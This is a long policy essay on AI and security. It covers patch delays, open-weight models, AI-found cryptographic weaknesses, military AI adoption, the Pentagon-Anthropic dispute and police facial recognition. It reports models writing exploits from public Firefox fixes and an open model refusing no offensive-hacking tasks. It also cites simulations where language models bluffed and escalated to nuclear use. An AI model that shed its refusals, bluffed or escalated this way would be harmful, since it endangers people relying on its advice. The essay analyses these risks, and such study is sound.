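Many organisations are slow to install fixes even when they know that attackers are exploiting the flaw. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack. About 8 percent were still unfixed after a year.

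At that rate, a three-month head start isn't long enough. Even if every fix were ready on the first day, between 8 and 50 percent of the flaws would still be open when the head start ended. Six or seven months would leave fewer open, but still at least 8 percent. These figures predate the 2026 models, which can help write and test fixes. Those models would help less when a hospital can't switch off a scanner to update it.

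Repairs can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would need only one click from the victim. The attacker's model only has to understand the repair, not find the flaw itself. The head start on that flaw may therefore last only days, even if the attacker's model is far behind in general.

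### How a lead is lost

Publication is the most obvious way to lose a lead. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did not harm defenders, and it let other researchers check the work. Publishing an attack on a system in use would be far riskier. Even an announcement without details helps a rival, because it shows that a search is worth funding.

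Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so it becomes much easier once a company starts selling the model. This is one reason a developer that keeps its model secret could hold its lead for longer than the publicly available figures suggest.

Theft of the model can end a lead on the first day, and the developer might not notice. Defenders would then plan their repairs around a head start they no longer had. Every organisation that holds an early copy is another place to steal it from, so giving intermediate checkpoints to government agencies could shorten the head start that early access is meant to create. Agencies could reduce this risk by using the model on the developer's machines instead of taking a copy.

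A developer can also end its own lead by publishing the weights. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though it also recognises that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on something that no provider can shut down. A hospital's security team might value all of these benefits. But open release tends to remove refusals. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those involving knowledge that could serve either medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model that is only as capable as last spring's closed model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the closed model was.

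### Why equal access can favour attackers first

Once a head start ends and both sides have the same tools, rising investment by both may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found this pattern in their models of invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In a ground war between small armies, for instance, the defender can't cover the whole border, so an attacker can go through a gap. If both armies grow enough, the defender can close the gaps.

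Suppose, for example, that a software program has 100 flaws and each side independently has a chance *x* of finding each one. Defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone exploits it. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it. The chance of that is *x*(1 − *x*), so attackers can use 100*x*(1 − *x*) flaws on average.

When *x* is 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have repaired one of them, which leaves 9. When *x* is 0.5, attackers find 50 and defenders have repaired 25 of them, which leaves 25. When *x* is 0.9, attackers find 90 and defenders have repaired 81 of them, which leaves 9. Better tools for everyone therefore increase the number of flaws left for attackers until each side finds half of all the flaws, and then reduce it.

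Much depends on the assumption that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a share *p* of it in time, attackers keep 100*x*(1 − *px*):

| Chance of finding a flaw, *x* | All repaired | 80 percent repaired | Half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

If defenders repair at most half of what they find, better tools help attackers all the way up to *x* = 1, and defenders never gain the later advantage. Verizon's figures suggest that the share repaired could easily be that low in the weeks after a large batch of discoveries.

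A head start helps most in the dangerous middle period, when tools find many flaws but not all of them. If each side finds 50 percent of flaws independently and defenders repair all the flaws they find, attackers can still exploit 25 percent of the total. If defenders get a better tool first and find 90 percent, that share falls to 5 percent. If attackers get the better tool first, it rises to 45 percent.

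The illustration also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit. This is a good argument for giving defenders the models that attackers will have. But attackers can also look for flaws in systems that nobody defends, such as an old router whose maker has gone out of business.

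It also treats each flaw as doing a little damage, although one may be enough to break in. If *x* is 0.9 and defenders repair every flaw they find, the chance that attackers have no flaw left is less than one in 10,000. Even if *x* is 0.99, the chance is only 37 percent. Finally, the number of flaws isn't fixed, because people and AI systems keep writing new software. This could favour defenders in the long run, since a developer can search new code before attackers see it, but that doesn't help protect software already in use.

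Biological weapons may not fit this pattern. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and give to people one by one. The human body also doesn't have a list of 100 flaws that doctors could work through. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that defenders would lose to some weapons however widely AI spread, because they must prepare for every threat while an attacker can choose the one they neglected. It concludes that a central authority has to get superintelligence first and keep the dangerous abilities from everyone else, which would require a permanent head start.

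One reader of the essay came to the opposite conclusion. This reader thinks biological weapons are slow and no small group could defeat a strong state, but considers it good that small groups can do some harm. When firearms let peasants kill knights, the powerful had to take the masses seriously. That history is a reason to fear a monopoly on force, but a pandemic would be a poor check on the powerful, since most of its victims would have no power. Biological attacks also require materials and laboratory skill, so defenders could stop them at points that don't exist in software. That supports controlling materials, but it doesn't mean defenders will have the advantage once everyone has the same AI.

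### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that malicious users of frontier AI were months away from threatening advanced systems. They advised company boards to check that protections would hold in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

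On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The lag figures don't account for resold access, which can let an attacker use a current closed model instead of one that is months behind.

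The NCSC added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In the illustration, this would mean attackers gained less from a higher *x* than from a low *p*. Organisations that hadn't dealt with weaknesses they could already have known about needed staff, money and automatic updates. They wouldn't have been much safer if their government had received a better model a few months early.

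This evidence is somewhat reassuring about the present, but the NCSC can count only detected attacks, and a state using a truly new method would try to stay hidden. The rise began in September, so it is also weak evidence of what will happen when open-weight models match the closed models of December.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that should take an attacker far too long to solve. Governments had already begun replacing many older methods because a large quantum computer could break them. The new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics.

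On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the country's own, urged operators of the most sensitive national networks to speed up this change immediately. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed a faster change the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

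Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect the American post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public.

The companies didn't name the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither they nor the government disclosed whether the findings weaken the mathematics or break it completely. Without these details, people online spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster. The confusion grew because Anthropic had just published unrelated work on possible theoretical weaknesses in two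 of the post-quantum algorithms. Those weaknesses don't seem serious enough to stop the move to post-quantum algorithms, and the NSA hasn't announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM, the affected algorithm it uses.

The American government heard first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private conversations to the summer and says Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. By this account, the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei, who doesn't name any sources, also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention this request.

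Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, while everyone else had to rely on public statements. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and called it a matter for "the domain of national security".

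This was a head start of the kind Zuckerberg recommends, and it has probably helped. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own change from several years away to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse says about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

Other repairs will take much longer. Some devices have built-in cryptographic checks that stop them from running tampered software. The NSA warns that these checks may be impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. The NCSC responded to the American warning by stressing the importance of its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

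If open-weight models reached the necessary ability six to seven months after the December announcement, in line with the lag Epoch AI reports for cybersecurity, they would do so in June or July 2027. That is around the time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish and about three and a half years before the British deadline. This estimate is rough. Open models could take longer to match the unreleased ones that found the weaknesses, and the attack might need more computing power than most criminals have. But the head start began before the announcement, because the companies had already made their discoveries. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do so without stealing anything.

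Fixing encryption later cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read when they can. If one of them learned how to break the encryption in 2028, it could read a diplomatic cable it recorded in 2026, even if the embassy had changed its encryption in between.

### How a rival might interpret the secrecy

The disclosure is an example of the security dilemma that early government access creates. Officials in Beijing would know that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for months, but not which algorithms were affected or whether the agency had spent that time preparing repairs or reading Chinese messages.

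Chinese officials were already worried about American models they couldn't get. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fears that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. An announcement that secret models had found weaknesses in the world's cryptography probably strengthened those fears, though it is too early to know how China will respond.

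China could respond by moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which would make it safer without making anyone else less safe. But if it tried to steal the American methods, or put its best models to work on finding similar weaknesses, the United States would have less time to finish its repairs. The announcement probably encourages all three responses. The American government could reduce the fear by naming the affected algorithms, so that everyone could replace those first, but it would also be telling attackers where to look and losing any intelligence it might gain from the weaknesses.

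The government may instead tighten control. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this work, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

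The companies have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but the separate discoveries support their argument. The companies have themselves restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Limits on sharing methods seem easier to justify than limits on looking for weaknesses. A clearance rule would probably also exclude most researchers in allied countries, who use the same cryptography.

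### Allies that depend on American access

In June 2026, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then later lifted both sets of restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) take this as a reminder that much of the world has access to frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it.

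They describe four scenarios, which depend on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others can't easily copy, partly because these companies have found ways to block distillation, and the American government sharply limits who can use the best ones. Allies might lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public would have to use weaker models. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

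If the gap is small, an ally that loses access to American models can switch to an open-weight model. On the 2026 figures, it would then be three to seven months behind. That is a minor loss if models improve slowly, but it could erase a defender's entire head start if they improve fast. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so the ally would depend on China instead of the United States, although nobody could take back the files it had downloaded.

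Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers find something in the AI supply chain that the United States can't easily do without. That leverage would be useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in the ones that threaten them most. Taiwan has it because it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Few countries can copy that quickly, and a government that starts now may gain leverage only after it has lost the access it wanted to protect.

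For defence, access to software fixes may matter more than access to the model. If an American company uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can send the fix to Norway and Brazil on the same day as to the United States. But the company is unlikely to search the software that runs a Norwegian hospital or a Brazilian tax office. To protect that software, those countries need the model, or somebody they trust to run it on their code, before attackers have an equally capable one.

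## What competition does to military use of AI

An army gains little from getting the strongest model first if it then takes two years to put it to use. Rival armies therefore compete over how fast they adopt AI as well as over how good it is. This competition could make them less careful in four steps:

1. Commanders come to believe that a rival will soon make decisions faster than they can.
2. They shorten testing to get new systems to their forces sooner.
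3. They pass more decisions to machines, because people have become the slowest part of the process.
4. The rival sees this and does the same, which confirms the commanders' original belief.

The third step can happen without anyone ordering it. Suppose an AI system proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer has a minute to check each. If a better system proposes 600, the officer has six seconds for each. The rules may still require a person to approve every strike, but the officer can do little except agree. The army could assign nine more officers or ignore most of the proposals, but it will be reluctant to do either if it thinks the enemy isn't waiting.

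### The American order to move faster

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior commanders on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race five times. He uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in an instruction to design systems so that parts can be replaced at commercial speed. He names no rival and says the United States already leads, so he fears losing that lead.

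| Deadline | What Hegseth orders |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency picks at least three AI projects to speed up |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Forces can use the new model |
| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" wording |
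| Six months | Seven leading projects give their first demonstrations |

One of the seven projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, would give the department's three million staff access to commercial models.

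The memorandum is good evidence for the second step. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He tells the department to treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He may mean the alignment of AI systems or only agreement among offices, but either way he is accepting less caution for more speed, as a developer in the race models does when it fears coming second.

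The order doesn't prove that officials have skipped any particular test, and they can't waive every requirement. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress's defence act for 2026 imposes binding terms while Hegseth demands wartime speed.

A short testing period is most likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 uses. Testers who try it 3,000 times have a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake, but those with time for only 300 trials have a 26 percent chance. Automated tests can run thousands of trials in a day, so 30 days may be plenty for a model that drafts memos. But 30 days is a short time for exercises with troops, which are the best way to find out how officers respond to a confident but wrong recommendation.

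Evidence for the third step is weaker. Agent Network is meant to support decisions, and Hegseth doesn't order anyone to remove people from those decisions. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, still see the department's drive to adopt AI as changing who has the authority to decide. The target example suggests how that authority could shift while the formal rules stay the same.

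### What China's army is doing

Chinese military planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would speed up command as well as guide weapons. The best public evidence of what the military is buying comes from contract notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the main suppliers, but newer private firms and universities also won contracts.

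*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) reports similar signs in patents, research papers and procurement records. Several procurement notices called for DeepSeek's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Such a claim could convince an American officer that China will decide faster. But it comes from the system's developers, and it doesn't show how good the assessments were.

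Contracts and patents are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it can do. In an earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found that Chinese defence experts worried their forces lacked good data, reliable systems and adequate testing. American planners who read only procurement notices would probably overestimate China's army.

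The fourth step, in which each side follows the other, is the hardest to establish. China was buying military AI well before Hegseth's memorandum, so those purchases can't be a response to it. Both armies might just be adopting a useful technology at the same time, as both adopted radios and computers. There is some evidence that they watch each other. Chinese military researchers, for example, studied AlphaGo as a sign of American power. That makes imitation plausible, but it doesn't show how much either army would slow down if the other did.

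### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" wording turned a contract negotiation with Anthropic into a public fight. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Hegseth's department had its own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic allowed Claude Gov to be used for analysing foreign intelligence and supporting offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

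That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

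Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that it is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

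Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. But the next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft contract.

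Commanders then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The order also covered contractors. Hegseth had called the company a threat. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that American forces were still using its products in operations in Iran in mid-March, and that the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month to begin replacing them.

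### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her within weeks and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first.

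Lin's ruling depended partly on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. The 2010 law that Hegseth cited covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, because the law gave him no power to impose it. The department could still choose another supplier.

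In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a 2018 law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

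On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

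The department didn't wait for a final answer. At the end of August, it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of September, it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

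### Who decides when a company holds the model

Anthropic had very little influence over how the military used a model after delivering it. Before delivery, it could train Claude to refuse some requests and write limits into a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits at issue were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's requests to Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. If officers had broken the limits on a classified network, the company would probably not have known.

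The supplier also had influence through its next model. A supplier can't patch a model like Claude the way it would patch ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. A military that wants every new model within 30 days therefore keeps returning to its suppliers. Hegseth's timetable is also hard to reconcile with the government's argument in court, because if a hostile supplier could poison an update, the department should want more time to examine each one.

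The number of suppliers mattered most. Hegseth could refuse Anthropic's terms because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models of roughly similar quality. Classified work on Claude was planned to end about seven months after his ultimatum, which is a reasonable measure of how long Anthropic's refusal could inconvenience the military. If only Anthropic had had a model that good, the government would have had to accept the company's limits, use a worse model or try to force it to comply.

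A supplier that insists on safety limits loses the contract to one that doesn't. Splitting access among companies therefore gave the government more control over military AI and made any single company's limits less effective. The same competitive pressure makes closely matched developers cut testing.

The argument that companies should lose such disputes is a serious one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Few people would want Amodei, whom nobody elected, to decide during a battle whether a weapon may fire. Michael complained of something close to this. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December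 2025 that the department would have to phone them for permission to make an exception to a limit.

But a company doesn't command troops by refusing in advance to sell a model for a particular use. The company is sometimes the only party that knows how the model fails. If officials ignore what it knows because another vendor doesn't mention the problem, they are still accountable for their decision, but it is badly informed. Congress could resolve much of the conflict by setting the same limits on autonomous weapons for every supplier, so that none would lose business by respecting them. The dispute over surveillance raises separate questions about power at home.

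### Language models in simulated crises

If officers rely more on language models for advice, the models' behavior in a crisis matters. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had a language model play each of eight imaginary countries, which could choose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three situations: a world with no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each situation, for a total of 150 runs.

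All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and tended to build up arms against each other. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to behave as an assistant. These models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

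Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model announced a move and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in about three-quarters of the games, though the attacks themselves were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

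GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew a deadline was approaching. Armies that compete to decide faster create deadlines for each other, so a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may give more dangerous advice in a real crisis.

Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The main weakness is that he built the simulation around a nuclear crisis, with nuclear weapons on the list of options and no real people to kill. He also had no human players to compare with the models, and by December 2026 developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones. The small number of games is a lesser weakness, because nuclear use in 20 of 21 games would be hard to reconcile with its being uncommon in this simulation, even if chance affected the results a good deal.

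In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to older OpenAI models. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the instructions. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. An officer who asked such a model how a particular foreign leader would react might therefore get a fluent answer that had little to do with that leader.

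### What the nuclear pledges cover

Several governments have promised not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France told a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

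The American-Chinese statement is more important politically because it includes the two leading AI powers, but it covers less, only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise while relying on AI to detect an attack, judge whether the warning was real, predict the enemy's next move and draw up the options. If the AI mistakenly reported that 200 missiles were on their way and advised that there were six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would have almost no chance of making a good one.

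The 2022 wording is better on this point because it mentions the information behind the decision. But it leaves each government to judge which actions are "critical" and whether an officer who approves a machine's assessment in a few seconds is really in control. Neither statement gives other countries a way to check whether its signatories comply.

Neither statement covers AI outside the nuclear forces. A conventional drone swarm that destroyed a country's missile launchers, or a cyberattack that blinded its early-warning radar, could push that country towards nuclear war even if humans made all its nuclear decisions.

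The order to remove Claude shows how wide this area is. Officials were to prioritise systems supporting nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). That doesn't establish that Claude was in any of those systems, and "supporting" could mean anything from scheduling maintenance to analysing warnings. Either pledge would permit many such uses.

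### How AI could give leaders more time

People have made dangerous mistakes in crises without AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. A different officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

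A good AI system could have compared the satellite data with weather, radar and earlier false alarms in seconds. It could also search intelligence for evidence against the prevailing view, or show a president how Beijing might interpret a military exercise. Sarah Kreps similarly hopes that advanced AI could prevent wars by predicting a rival's reactions. Payne's models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and whether to trust them. Advisers could use that ability to question a plan, even if nobody should trust the models to choose one.

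Combining all the evidence in one system carries its own danger, however. If two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 100, and they fail independently, both will give one on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average. But if one AI model interprets the data from both, a single error could make both appear to confirm an attack. An army would be safer using AI as an extra check alongside separate sensors and analysts than as a replacement for them.

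Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide, unless competition shortens the warning they get. Suppose a president must respond within ten minutes of a warning and analysts need eight of them to assess it, which leaves two minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to three minutes, the president has seven. But if the rival uses AI to plan and launch attacks faster, so that the warning comes only five minutes before the president must respond, the president is back to two minutes. Both countries would have spent a great deal of money without giving their leaders more time to think, and both would depend on the AI's assessment.

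The gain is more likely to last if governments also reduce the pressure to respond quickly. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Its leaders have time to check the warning and to wait for more evidence if the AI and the analysts disagree.

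## Police access, power at home and oversight

Two armies can limit what they build by agreement because each answers to a government that can sign a treaty and keep it. Police can't make a similar agreement with criminals, who don't negotiate as a group and aren't bound by each other's promises. If criminals get better AI, police will want better AI too, and any limit on it has to come from their own country's laws, courts and budgets.

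Police also differ from armies in whom they watch. An army watches mostly foreigners, but a police force may have to look through the lives of thousands of innocent citizens to find one offender, and the state is supposed to serve those citizens and answer to them. Two of the conditions in Zuckerberg's proposal therefore conflict inside a single country, because giving police more power against offenders makes it harder for citizens to outweigh the state.

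### How a race abroad reaches police at home

Police may buy AI from the same companies as the armies in an arms race, even though police take no part in the race themselves. OpenAI, Google and xAI sell general-purpose models to the American military, and the same model can sort the messages of a foreign militia or a trade union equally well. A supplier that drops a restriction to win a defence contract will find it harder to insist on that restriction with a police department.

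Militaries can also pass tools built for war directly to police. Since the 1990s the Pentagon has given American police forces surplus equipment, from rifles to armoured vehicles. Software would be easier to pass on, because an army can hand over a copy and keep its own.

Emergencies speed up these transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks. The NSA later relied on one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. A rival's sudden lead in AI might have the same effect.

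It isn't clear how much of the growth in police AI comes from rivalry between states. Police forces have bought cameras and databases for decades to deal with ordinary crime, and they would probably use facial recognition even if the United States and China were not rivals.

### Finding wanted people in a crowd

In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with a list of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer. Police in Western Australia tried this for five months in 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations and made 122 arrests, about one per 11,300 faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people whose welfare they wanted to check.

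Nine of the 292 alerts pointed to the wrong person. Police divide nine by the number of faces scanned and get an error rate of 0.00065 percent. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides by the number of alerts and gets 3.08 percent. Both figures are correct. A passer-by had a tiny chance of setting off a false alert, but about one in 32 alerts was wrong. The police commissioner said that none of the nine led to an arrest, though each led to an encounter with police. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police calculation. It also objects that police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", which better accuracy wouldn't change.

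London's police have used live facial recognition for longer. It led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The software falsely flagged ten people in that period, eight of them black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Even with so few cases, chance alone is a poor explanation. If 40 percent of the people passing the cameras were black and everyone was equally likely to be falsely flagged, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be black is only about 1 in 80.

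The list, as well as the software, may be a cause. If it contains many black men, the system will tend to mistake other black men for them. The civil-liberties group Statewatch argues in *Cop out* that correcting bias in AI systems does nothing about discrimination in policing itself, and that the technology may make discriminatory policing look objective.

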